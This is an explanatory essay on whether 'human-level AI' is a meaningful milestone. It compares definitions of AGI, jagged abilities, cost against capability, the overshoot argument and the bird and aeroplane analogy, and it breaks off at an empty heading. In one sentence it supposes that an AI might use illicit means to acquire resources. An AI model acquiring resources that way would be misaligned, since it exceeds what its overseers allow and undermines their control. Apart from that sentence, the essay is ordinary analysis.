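# Is human-level AI a meaningful milestone?

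## What "human-level AI" means

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do roughly everything a person can do. People use the idea mostly as a milestone. Researchers forecast the year it will arrive, several AI companies have made it (or something close to it) their stated goal, and a good deal of planning about jobs, safety and regulation assumes that the world will look different afterward. Critics object that no real machine would fit the milestone, because an AI's abilities improve at different rates, so the first one to match people at everything would already be far ahead of them at most things. The strength of that objection depends on which of the many definitions of human-level AI is used.

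The wording above follows AI Impacts (2014), a research group that studies how AI may develop. It defined human-level AI as AI that can "reproduce everything a human can do, approximately". Much of the difficulty is in deciding what "approximately" allows. Suppose machines replaced every hairdresser and gave haircuts that were a little worse in some respects but far cheaper. AI Impacts leaves open whether that would count as matching hairdressers. If it does not, machines could take every job in the economy without anyone having built human-level AI. If it does, because customers prefer the cheap haircut, the definition is too easy to meet, since plenty of ordinary machines already make things that buyers prefer to what a person makes.

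The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) overlaps in much of its meaning with "human-level AI". It means AI with broad abilities, and most definitions set the required breadth and skill by comparison with people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud about systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's paper, coined it again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. The definition in that book requires self-understanding, autonomy and the ability to learn to solve new kinds of problems, but does not mention human performance. Later definitions again compare AI with people, but they differ on which tasks and which people to use. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that the shared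 term creates an "illusion of consensus" among researchers who disagree about what they are trying to build.

### Which tasks, and which people

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". "Most" is a much weaker requirement than "all". If AI did 60% of paid work, the economy would still need people for the rest, but it may not need them if AI did everything. AI Impacts thinks "all" is too strict if taken literally. A few customers who insisted on human waiters would then be enough to keep AI from ever counting as human-level, although their preference would have little practical effect. For some purposes, a smaller set of tasks can be the right one. For example, someone who worries about AI speeding up its own development may only care whether it can do what AI researchers do.

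Whether the machine needs a body is a separate choice, and recent definitions tend not to require one. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) leaves out motor skills and touch to measure the mind rather than limbs and sensors. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposes a series of levels. According to the summary in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), physical skill makes a system more general on these levels but is not required. An AI could therefore reach AGI by either standard without being able to do physical jobs such as plumbing. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, Replacement AI, for AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, more effectively and cheaply than people do.

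People also differ enormously in their ability at any given kind of mental work. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* counts this as one of two core problems with the phrase "human level". Morris and colleagues address it by using percentiles to define levels of AGI. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent" AGI performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" one at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. In ordinary speech, "human-level" could mean any of the first three levels, but an employer hiring a translator would see a difference between the median candidate and the best in a hundred.

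Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose a different reference group, a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. They propose giving these adults and AI systems the same tests, then reporting what share of the sample each system beats in each of ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. One result they single out is a system that scores above the median in all ten. Most people would not meet that standard. If the ten scores were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in every faculty. Mental abilities tend to go together, so the real share would be higher. If the scores followed bell curves and every pair had a correlation of 0.5, it would be one in eleven.

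### Overall, or at each thing

So it matters a lot whether "human-level" means competitive with a person overall, with strengths at some tasks making up for weaknesses at others, or at least as good as a person at every task.

AI Impacts sets aside the overall reading as too hard to define usefully. Companies already pay more for some machines than they would for a worker, and by that measure a microscope might be superhuman. A machine can be worth as much as a person without having any of the traits that make people interested in human-level AI, such as agency, superior cognitive abilities or a tendency to drive people out of work. AI Impacts therefore adopts the stricter reading, under which AI matches or beats people at every task in a stated set. A clearer label for this is "at-least-human-level AI". Katja Grace (2015) raised the possibility of a label like this in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost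 AI*, because "human-level" suggests a machine competing with people on an even footing.

At-least-human-level AI need not be superintelligent, meaning far more capable than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. It could be superhuman at most tasks and only just adequate at a few. AI Impacts acknowledges that, under this stricter reading, predictions about how human-level AI will affect the world may come true before any machine technically qualifies.

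The two readings differ mainly because AI is jagged, meaning well above human level at some tasks and below it at others. The term "jagged intelligence" comes from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, according to *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026). The gaps are often hard to see from outside. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes models that answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to a similar one. It also cites a 2023 field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks but made their work worse on others that appeared similar. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) attributes the jaggedness to training data, which is rich for some abilities and thin for others.

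Hendrycks and colleagues' scoring system divides cognition into ten areas worth 10% each, with 100% meaning AGI. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% in total, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. A system that was perfect in the other nine areas but had no long-term memory would score 90%, which looks nearly human, yet it could not keep anything it learned on the job. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the total can hide such a gap and recommend publishing the score for each area alongside it.

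### At any cost, or at human cost

Grace distinguishes AI that can do what people do at any cost from AI that can do it for what it costs to hire a person. She argues that the first kind could plausibly come years earlier and should matter much less to the economy. But people often imagine the two arriving together because they lack separate words for them.

OpenAI's o3 model shows how far apart the two can be. The test was the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that o3 scored 87.5% on 100 non-public puzzles. A few months earlier, *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) reported on 1,729 paid online workers who tried the public puzzles.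 They averaged 64.2% on the harder of the two public sets, with three tries at each puzzle.

o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle to get those results, which look comfortably superhuman. It generated about 57 million tokens (fragments of words) per puzzle, the length of dozens of very long novels. ARC Prize put the cost at about $4,560 a puzzle, using prices it revised later, and said that a person would do one for roughly $5, which made o3 about 900 times as expensive. With six attempts per puzzle, o3 still scored 75.7%, which is above the workers' average. That cost $26 a puzzle, about five times the human price.

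The comparison is rough because the workers and o3 faced different puzzles. On the public set that the workers attempted, o3 scored 91.5% in its expensive mode. OpenAI had also trained it on most of the public training puzzles, while the workers got only a short tutorial. The workers' 64.2% is an average over people of very different ability. A third of them solved every puzzle they tried from the harder set, and a sixth solved none. About ten people attempted each puzzle, and for 98.8% of the puzzles at least one of them found the answer. So o3 beat the typical paid worker but fell short of the best of the ten or so people who tried each puzzle. ARC Prize noted that the roughly 9% of public puzzles o3 failed were straightforward for humans. Whether o3 was "human-level" at ARC-AGI depends on which person one compares it with and how much one spends running it.

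For this one test, the any-cost version came first, and the cost began to fall steeply within about a year. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, an article about the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, reports that a score of 88% had cost roughly $4,500 a puzzle a year earlier and describes the new model's efficiency gains as stark.

It is less clear how general the gap is. In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* compared AI agents doing software tasks with a human engineer at about $120 an hour. At the task lengths where they were cheapest, the agents cost between 40 cents and $40 for each hour of human work they replaced. Near the limit of what they could do, the cost rose sharply. o3 cost about $350 an hour on tasks that take a person an hour and a half, and it failed half of them. Ord cautions that the prices for OpenAI's models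 were estimates and may be several times too high. The method probably inflates the figures further, because Ord divides the budget a model needs to reach its limit by a task length, and that budget also pays for much longer tasks. The evidence that frontier AI costs more than people is therefore weak for software, though it was overwhelming for o3 on the puzzles.

Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers what happens if AI improves mainly by using more computing power each time someone runs it. The first human-level systems might then cost more than the workers they could replace. This could be useful, because researchers could study the systems and show them to world leaders before they were cheap enough to transform the economy.

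### What a milestone is for

No definition is correct in itself, so it is sensible to choose one based on what people want to use the milestone for. It has three main uses.

Forecasters need a milestone worded clearly enough that people who disagree about AI in general could still agree afterwards on whether it had happened and roughly when, even if the milestone itself isn't important. In surveys, for instance, AI researchers estimate when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "As good as a person" isn't clear enough, as the argument over o3 shows, unless someone also specifies the tasks, the person and the price.

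A milestone can also signal that something else is about to change, and different versions of human-level AI are useful for predicting different changes. AI Impacts considers human-level AI at any cost relevant to how the public will react and whether an AI might use illicit means to acquire resources. It considers human-level AI at human cost relevant to the labour market, very fast economic growth, and whether ordinary commercial development could accelerate into an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. A milestone is a poor signal if the change tends to come well before it or long after.

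The last job is to trigger a plan, such as a contract clause, safety rule or new law that takes effect once AI reaches the stated level. The trigger has to come early enough for the plan to be useful, and it has to be hard to dispute when money or power depends on it. A threshold chosen to meet those demands can differ from what anyone means by human level. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Accountants could check that figure, but Hendrycks and colleagues object that it measures the wrong thing, since a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent.

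## The argument that AI passes human level before it reaches it

An AI that has to match people at every task reaches human level only when its weakest ability does, and by then its other abilities have had time to pass it. Grace pointed out in 2015 that a human-level AI built that year would have been far better than people at arithmetic, because computers already were. If skills develop at different rates, the same will be true of many other skills by the time an AI has the full human set. Grace thought most people would consider such a machine extremely superhuman.

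Grace had made the same point in September 2014 in *Superintelligence Reading Group*, notes for a group reading the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. AI Impacts reprinted the passage on its wiki under the heading "'Human-level' is superhuman". Moeller, in *Simon Moeller's Shortform*, later applied the argument to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. These models know more about most topics than any one person, but they are worse than people at strategic planning and at staying coherent over long periods. Moeller expects them to be superhuman overall once they catch up in these two areas.

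The overshoot argument is about what AI can do on the day it reaches human level, so it would be just as strong if all progress stopped the next day. It is easily confused with the argument that progress would continue past human level. One reader of Grace's 2014 notes asked why engineers couldn't make the AI train stop at "Humanville". Another made the second argument, replying that anyone who had worked out how to get there would probably know enough to keep going.

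### Turing's early version

Part of the idea is almost as old as the electronic computer. In February 1947 Alan Turing gave a lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), a machine that Britain's National Physical Laboratory was planning to build. A "computer" could then still mean a person who did calculations for a living. Turing's working rule was that the ACE could do any job a human computer could do, "in one ten-thousandth of the time". The lecture, reprinted in *The Essential Turing* (2004), makes an exception for jobs too trivial to be worth giving to the machine, presumably because someone had to prepare the instructions and feed them in on punched cards.

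For this one occupation, then, Turing expected the machine to do the work of about 10,000 people as soon as it could do the work at all, with no period in which it was roughly as good as one person.

Turing did not think that speed would make the ACE intelligent, and considered a large memory more fundamental. The ACE was going to be 10,000 times faster than a person, but its main memory would hold only about 200,000 binary digits, which Turing compared to the memory of a minnow. He guessed that the human brain held ten billion, or 50,000 times as many. By the time its memory matched a person's and it could be called human-level, the machine would already have been far faster than a person.

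### How large the overshoot would be

The argument has three premises:

1. An AI is human-level only if it is at least as good as people at every task in a stated set.
2. Its abilities reach human level at different times.
3. Once an ability reaches human level, it keeps improving at least until the last one arrives.

It follows that when an AI first becomes human-level, every ability except the last to reach human level is already above it. How far above depends on how fast the abilities improve and how far apart in time they reach human level.

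Let t_i be the year ability i reaches human level, and let T be the year the last ability does. If ability i grows by a factor of g_i each year, it is g_i^(T − t_i) times human level in year T, or 2^(T − t_i) times if it doubles each year.

Suppose an AI reaches human level at five abilities, one each in years 0, 2, 4, 6 and 10. The table shows its level at each ability in year 4, when it has reached human level at three, and in year 10, when it has done so at all five.

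| Ability | Year it reaches human level | Level in year 4 (doubling yearly) | Level in year 10 (doubling yearly) | Level in year 10 (growing 10% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 16 | 1,024 | 2.6 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 256 | 2.1 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 64 | 1.8 |
| D | 6 | 1/4 | 16 | 1.5 |
| E | 10 | 1/64 | 1 | 1 |

The numbers are dramatic because of the doubling. If the AI's abilities grew by 10% a year instead, it would still be better than people at four of the five, but someone who used it might well describe it as human-level.

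If each ability doubles every year, the date when the AI officially reaches human level looks rather arbitrary. In year 9 the AI is at 512, 128, 32 and 8 times human level at four abilities but at half human level at the fifth, ability E, so it doesn't qualify. It qualifies a year later, when E reaches human level. Whether that last year makes any difference to the world depends on what E is.

The overshoot also depends on which abilities are on the list. Adding a sixth ability that arrives in year 15 would delay the milestone by five years and multiply each of the year-10 figures by 32, even though the technology would be the same. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that there is no canonical set of tasks for comparing machines with people, and no agreed way to combine the results. If so, there is no single correct figure for the overshoot.

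A looser definition of human-level AI reduces the overshoot but doesn't eliminate it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, defines AGI as a system at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. If "most" means three out of five, the AI in the example reaches this milestone in year 4, when it is 16 times as good as people at its best ability and almost useless at its worst. Genewein and colleagues still expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already are.

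Under a stricter definition, an AI that only just reaches human level is already superhuman. *Keep the Future Human* uses "full" AGI for a system that performs at or above the level of top human experts on essentially all cognitive tasks, and points out that no human can do this. It would take a large group of experts to match such a system. An AI that only just equalled the best tax lawyer, the best number theorist and the best translator of Hungarian poetry could do all three jobs, which no person could, without being better than those experts at any of them.

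### Speed, copies and recall

An AI can do a task faster than a person without doing it better, so speed needs separate treatment. The argument from speed also doesn't depend on the second premise. If all five abilities in the example had arrived on the same day, the AI could still have been far faster than people at all of them.

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow with more computing power. An AI can take in information and produce output faster than a person. It can also process information faster internally, because more hardware can run each step more quickly or run more steps in parallel. It can have a far larger working memory, and current systems have already memorised large parts of the internet. Because an AI is made of data, it can move to better hardware, copy itself exactly, along with everything it has learned,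 and share experience directly between copies.

The ability to copy AI may matter most for what the first human-level AI would be like. A human expert takes decades to train, and a second one takes just as long. When one copy of a model can do a task, all of them can, and the company that trained it already has many computers to run copies on. *Evolving definitions of powerful AI*, a compilation, quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who in 2024 described a future "powerful AI" whose training hardware could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. If that is right, many copies of the first AI that can do a given job as well as a person would be available from the start.

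For writing, the speed advantage is already in that range. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* reports that a 2026 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek produces 78.1 tokens per second. *Output per frontier AI model* (Thompson, 2026) gives a ratio of 1.33 tokens per word, so the model writes about 3,500 words a minute. An adult reads roughly 250 words a minute and types perhaps 50, so the model writes about 14 times as fast as a person reads and 70 times as fast as a person types. Thompson assumes that a person produces about 20,000 words a day, presumably counting speech, and the DeepSeek model would produce that many in less than six minutes.

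Some systems are much faster. Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI claimed 1,000 tokens per second, or about 45,000 words a minute, for a model it announced in February. In the same month, Anthropic began offering a faster version of Claude Opus 4.6 at six times the normal price.

The DeepSeek model accepts up to a million tokens of text at once, which is about seven and a half books by Thompson's measure and would take a person around 50 hours to read. The model may not use all of that text well, but no person can hold seven books in mind word for word.

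Writing speed overstates how fast these models finish a job, because many generate long reasoning before they answer. o3's expensive run on the ARC-AGI puzzles used about 56,000 tokens for each attempt. At the DeepSeek model's speed, one attempt would take 12 minutes, which isn't obviously faster than a person. Amodei also noted that an AI may have to wait for the physical world or for other software. For example, an AI chemist that thinks 100 times as fast as a human still has to wait for a reaction to finish.

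Copies also can't always substitute for speed. *Superintelligence 5*, a later set of Grace's notes, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. Someone working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one person would. Copies help most when the work can be divided into parts, as hand calculation could be in Turing's day.

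### Testing the assumptions

**Abilities might rise together.** A bigger model trained with more computing power tends to improve at many things at once, which would bring the dates when they reach human level closer together. If all five abilities in the example reached human level within a single year, none would be above twice human level at the end of it, even with yearly doubling. This is a good objection to the claim that AI will far overshoot human level in every ability. Some overshoot would remain, though, because computers passed people at arithmetic decades ago and will still be far ahead at it when the other abilities reach human level.

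But the abilities that arrived early are often ones that people can already get from a tool. A person with a calculator is superhuman at arithmetic too. In *AGI won't be a big deal*, an undated exchange on the forum LessWrong, one participant argued that an AI would still have an edge, because people have to type their thoughts and read the answer off a screen. Another objected that running on a computer doesn't let an AI use a calculator, any more than it lets a word processor play video games. That objection is weaker now that models routinely operate other software. Even so, superhuman arithmetic adds little when people already have calculators, so passing human level early matters mainly for abilities that people can't easily get from a tool.

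Genewein and colleagues point out that the standard also changes over time, because better technology raises human performance. They fix it at roughly what the median person can do today. If AI were instead compared with people using the latest AI, it might match unaided people at everything and still not count as human-level.

Some tasks have a ceiling on performance. Nobody can play noughts and crosses much better than a careful adult, because a careful adult never loses. An AI can't improve past such a ceiling, however early it reaches human level at the task. If all its early abilities had ceilings just above human level, it could reach the human-level milestone without being much better than people at anything, except perhaps in speed and cost.

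It is unclear how often this happens. Forecasting is a plausible case, since many events are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* accepts that prediction has real limits but concludes that they leave AI room to improve substantially on human intelligence. A test can also have a ceiling when the task doesn't, because a model that already gets every question right can't score higher even if it keeps improving.

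**Quality has no natural unit.** The formula assumes that an ability can be multiplied. That makes sense for speed, because time has a true zero and equal units, but it's much less clear what it would mean to be 1,024 times as good as a person at negotiating. *Superintelligence 5* argues that there is no obvious way to multiply the quality of intelligence in general by a particular factor, partly because a mind can be better in different ways.

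Even when performance can be expressed in numbers, the choice of measure can change how much better than people an AI appears to be. Suppose people label 95% of a set of images correctly and an AI labels 99.95%. The AI's accuracy is about 5% higher, but its error rate is 100 times lower, at one image in 2,000 rather than one in 20.

One way around the problem is to count people. Genewein and colleagues describe superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time. This gives a rough scale, but it works poorly for tasks where extra people don't help. A thousand mediocre poets working together will not write a great poem. For abilities like that, the 1,024 in the table means only "well above human level". The argument still holds, because its conclusion requires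 the AI to be better than people but not a definite number of times better.

The first human-level AI might cost more than a person and, as AI Impacts warns, might also be much slower. Its speed would then be a disadvantage, and there would be few copies. Someone who saw it working might not consider it superhuman.

Human-level AI probably wouldn't stay more expensive than a person for long. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, and they cite evidence that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls thirteenfold a year on average. An AI that began at 900 times the cost of a person, as o3 did on the ARC-AGI puzzles, would cost the same as a person in about five years at the slower rate and in under three at the faster one. Genewein and colleagues caution that more advanced AI might need much more computing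 power, which would slow the decline.

In the meantime, the newest systems would keep improving. If abilities kept doubling in the five-ability example, the AI that first met the standard in year 10 would become affordable in year 15. By then, its successors would be at 32 times human level in even their weakest ability. So a high initial price makes overshoot less noticeable when AI first reaches human level, but it could leave the best AI much further ahead by the time human-level AI is cheap enough to replace workers.

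**A simulated brain would have every ability at once.** Brain emulation is the one clear route to AI that is simply human-level. It means copying the structure of a particular person's brain into a computer in enough detail that the simulation thinks as that person does. If it worked, every t_i would equal T, and the formula would give 1 for each ability.

In the LessWrong exchange, one participant thought brain emulations showed that human-level AI need not be better than people at anything, but the other counted an emulation as a human and expected almost any other human-level AI to have a different mix of strengths. Both thought early emulations could be hard to run. One estimated that the processing hardware would cost just under $70 million, using the lowest estimate of the brain's computing power, and the other expected simulated neurons to work more slowly than real ones.

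An emulation would also fall short of the strict definition. A simulated accountant who never learned the violin couldn't play it, so the emulation would be as good as one person but worse than other people at most of what they do. Because it would be software, its owners could run a thousand copies, pause them, and move them to faster computers as these became available. The copies could eventually finish a year's accounts in an afternoon, with no more talent for accountancy than the original accountant had.

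## What the comparison with birds and aeroplanes shows

Flight is the usual example of a technology that surpassed nature in some abilities without ever matching it in all of them. Aeroplanes passed birds long ago in speed, load and range, but they still can't perch on a branch or feed themselves. Nobody treats the arrival of a "bird-level aeroplane" as a milestone in aviation.

As in the overshoot argument, aeroplanes gained different abilities at different times. The Wright Flyer of 1903 could lift a man, which no living bird can do. It was slower than a swift, which reaches about 110 km/h in level flight, but by 1913 racing aeroplanes exceeded 200 km/h. Aeroplanes took longer to match birds in range. In 2022 a godwit flew about 13,500 km without food or rest, and no aeroplane flew further than that without refuelling until 1946, when a US Navy patrol plane flew 18,000 km from Australia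 to Ohio. It averaged about 330 km/h, so by the time an aeroplane matched birds in range, it was already about three times as fast as a swift and could lift far more than any bird.

Writers often use birds and aeroplanes to make a point about design. *When Planes Fly Better than Birds* (2025), for instance, asks whether AI should think as people do, given that fixed wings worked better than flapping ones. Whether human-level AI is a meaningful milestone is a separate question, since a machine could work quite unlike a bird and still be exactly as good as one. Joscha Bach comes closer to this question in an essay quoted by the Future of Life Institute, which observes that the speed of the fastest birds did not limit aeroplanes. Bach expects artificial minds to be faster, more accurate and more alert than human ones.

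Speed is the easiest case for Bach because everyone agrees how to measure it. Energy efficiency is harder because the result depends on the measure. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compared two animals with ten machines. One measure was weight times distance flown per unit of energy, on which a wandering albatross scores about 2.2 and a Boeing 747 about 0.6. AI Impacts at first concluded that evolution was narrowly ahead, but reversed that conclusion in 2022 after adding the Zephyr, a solar-powered Airbus aircraft that scores 112. On distance per unit of energy alone, the monarch butterfly scores about 200 times higher than the Zephyr, largely because it weighs so little.

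The Zephyr's score is suspiciously high. An aircraft that efficient would have to glide at least 1,100 metres forward for every metre of height it lost, and the best gliders manage about 70. AI Impacts did not count the energy that the Zephyr gains from sunlight or that the albatross gains from the wind, so the score is probably due more to uncounted solar energy than to good design. Whether aeroplanes have reached bird-level efficiency therefore depends on whether the measure takes weight into account and whether it counts energy from sunlight.

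### The satire on bird jobs

Alexey Guzey's *Planes are still decades away from displacing most bird jobs* (2022) is a satirical essay, written partly with the language model GPT-3. The narrator is unimpressed by aeroplanes because they are narrow machines, whereas birds are the only known "general flight" machines, and engineers are nowhere close to "bird-level abilities". No aeroplane can catch a goat and throw it off a cliff, as an eagle can, or push a rival's eggs out of a nest, as a cuckoo chick can. The narrator dismisses flying high and fast as gaming the benchmarks, and concludes that birds' jobs in message delivery, cargo and hunting are safe for decades. If aeroplanes do improve, the narrator adds, pigeons can retrain to supervise them.

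In Dresden Codak's *Artificial Flight and Other Myths* (2010), learned birds concede that gliders are useful but say they fall far short of "Strong A.F.", which requires passing the Tern Test by convincing an average bird that the machine is a bird. The piece parodies Turing's proposal that a machine should try to pass for a person in conversation. *Turing Test Considered Harmful* had already argued in earnest that passing Turing's test is not a sensible goal for AI.

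One commenter found Guzey's analogy hard to follow and interpreted it as comparing large language models to aeroplanes and people to birds. On this reading, the models will soon do many of the most important things that human minds do, but people will always be better at some others, such as motor control or humour. Those human advantages would no more show that nobody has "solved intelligence" than the eagle's advantages over aeroplanes show that nobody has solved flight.

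On this reading, the satire makes a good case that matching birds at everything is a poor signal of when aeroplanes start to matter. Rodney Brooks, in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, points out that aeroplanes had a major impact on war within two decades and sped up the mail from their earliest days. They did so without being able to perch. No single bird could meet this standard either, since eagles can't hover and hummingbirds can't lift a goat. Guzey's narrator combines the best abilities of several species, much as the strictest definitions of AGI combine those of several human experts.

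The satire is less helpful to someone who doesn't already know how aeroplanes turned out. In 1895 a sceptical bird could have said that human gliders couldn't take off from level ground or stay up for an hour, and those gaps mattered a great deal. The essay doesn't explain how to tell in advance which missing abilities matter, like sustained flight, and which don't, like throwing goats off cliffs. Another commenter suggested asking whether anybody would want the ability. Engineers could perhaps build a flying machine that dragged goats off cliffs and digested them for fuel, but nobody has a reason to, because petrol and solar panels are better sources of energy.

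### Abilities that aeroplanes never gained

People do want some of the abilities that birds have and aeroplanes lack. Brooks, a roboticist, accepts in *[FoR&AI] Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test* that aeroplanes carry us faster and further than something more like a bird would, but adds that "a little more bird would not be all bad". Aeroplanes never solved what Brooks calls the problem of personal flight. People still can't rise from a lawn and settle on a high branch, and taking off and landing anywhere at will requires a large and very noisy machine.

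Engineers are still trying to reproduce some of what birds do. *Robot flies like a bird* (Schreiber, 2024) describes PigeonBot II, a robot that David Lentink built with real pigeon feathers to find out how birds stay stable without a vertical tail fin. Aeroplanes need the fin, and doing without it could make them significantly more efficient. So more than a century after aeroplanes became useful, they still lack at least one ability of birds that would be commercially valuable.

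This weakens the commenter's reading of Guzey. Aeroplanes have "solved flight" from London to New York, but not from a garden to a rooftop. If cheap, quiet personal flight became available, it would change where people lived and how cities were built, even though jets have been far ahead of birds for generations. So the last abilities to arrive can have large effects of their own. It doesn't follow that "bird-level" would be a good name for that change, because personal flight would matter just as much if the machine still couldn't catch a goat, as some eagles can.

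Brooks also uses flight to argue that human-level AI is far away. *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, written around 2020, compares deep learning (the training of large neural networks) to the engine that made powered flight possible, and reaching human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon. Aeroplanes would transform the world but never get to the Moon, because that took rockets, which work on different principles. Progress in AI so far has not fitted this analogy. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, written in February 2026, finds that AI has kept improving fairly predictably as companies build larger data centres, with no change of approach as great as the one from propellers to rockets.

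### Bird muscle and the date of powered flight

So far, mostly critics of human level as a milestone have used the comparison with birds, but Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, uses it to defend the idea. His *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021) imagines two people in the late 1800s arguing about when flying machines will arrive. Shorty thinks the main obstacle is the engine, and that a working machine should follow within a few years once engines deliver as much power for their weight as bird muscle does. Longs replies that nobody understands how birds soar or steer, and that evolution needed billions of generations to produce them.

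Shorty turned out to be right about the timing. Kokotajlo had guessed this before looking up any figures, and then found that the Wright brothers' engine had a power-to-weight ratio close to that of bird muscle. A research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collected data on other engines of the period. The data show that the ratio rose over time and that powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle. Kokotajlo concludes that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, but not the decade in which it appeared.

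Kokotajlo lists several gaps in the data. Nanjajjar could not find the power or weight of many engines. Most of the steam figures use the weight of a whole locomotive, so the engines alone would have more power for their weight, perhaps twice as much. The figure for birds comes from a single species, although Kokotajlo thinks doubling or halving it would not change the result much. None of this seems likely to move the crossing point by more than a decade or two.

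More seriously, the result is a retrodiction, a "prediction" of something that has already happened. In a later forum discussion, a critic objected that not looking up the data beforehand doesn't make it a prediction. Anyone who knows that aeroplanes appeared soon after light petrol engines already knows part of the answer. The critic also thought the match was off by an order of magnitude. A defender of the example replied that forecasting AI even that precisely would beat every other method they knew of, but agreed that a forecast made in 1890 would have been far more impressive.

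Engine power was also not enough. The engine in Samuel Langley's rival aircraft had nearly four times the power-to-weight ratio of the Wrights', but the aircraft fell into the Potomac twice in late 1903. Brooks says the missing piece in such failures was control, which the Wrights worked out. They did so soon after the engines were ready, which fits Kokotajlo's claim about the decade, but this is only one case. Brooks thinks intelligence needs at least a hundred such missing pieces.

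The forecast also worked only because Shorty chose the right feature of birds. Suppose someone in 1895 had predicted that flying machines would arrive when they matched an albatross in energy efficiency. By AI Impacts' figures, the Wright Flyer was about 50 times less efficient than an albatross, and a Boeing 747 still falls short. The forecaster's condition would have remained unmet long after people were crossing oceans by air. Kokotajlo makes a similar point about arguments that AI must learn from as little data as people do. Aeroplanes fly despite wasting energy at a rate that would kill a bird, and AI might likewise manage without the data efficiency that brains need. Kokotajlo calls flight only weak evidence about AI, and would like a study of other inventions with a counterpart in nature to find out whether flight was typical.

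The AI equivalent of bird muscle is the computing power of the human brain. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* report used several such comparisons to estimate how much computation training AGI would take and when companies would have that much. Its forecast centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten judges that the comparisons have held up well. But the forecast now looks about twenty years too late, chiefly because Cotra expected better algorithms to make computation about 30% more effective each year, when the real figure was about 200%. Overall, Cotra's model projected that effective computing power would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. A trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one.

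A later version of the model gives 2030 when it uses the measured rates. That matches what many forecasters now expect, but they could be wrong, and Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that Cotra's average of very different anchors may have produced a sensible estimate by luck. Still, a level taken from biology can help predict when a technology will arrive, even if no machine is ever at that level overall. For example, the Wrights' engine was about as good as bird muscle, but the Flyer as a whole was worse than a sparrow at nearly everything except lifting a man.

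This only partly defends human level as a milestone. Shorty compares the machine's inputs (engine power or computation) with the animal's, whereas "human-level AI" normally refers to what the machine can do. Someone could use the brain's computing power to forecast when AI will transform the economy without asking whether any system matches people at every task.

### Different aims

The comparison fails in one important respect, because the builders of aeroplanes wanted to move people and goods, not to replace birds at everything birds do. Once aeroplanes could carry people and goods, nobody would pay for most of birds' other abilities, so aeroplanes never acquired them.

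AI companies aim to build systems that can do human work in general, or most of it in the case of OpenAI's charter. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, researchers took up the term AGI to return the field to its original goal of broadly capable, humanlike machines, when some felt that colleagues were too absorbed in single tasks such as chess. Employers already pay people for almost every ability that AI lacks, so companies can make money by closing the gap. Aeroplane makers had no such reason to catch up with birds, so aeroplanes give little support to the commenter's assumption that people will always stay ahead at motor control or humour.

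The gaps may also matter more while they last. An aeroplane doesn't need to perch to get its passengers to Sydney, but much human work is one connected process, so a single missing ability can hold up the rest.

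## The case for keeping human level as a target

When one missing ability can hold up a whole process, the last ability AI gains may matter more than all the earlier ones. A defender of human level as a milestone can therefore accept the overshoot argument and still hold that the last ability could turn AI from a tool people use into something that can replace them.

### From tool to worker

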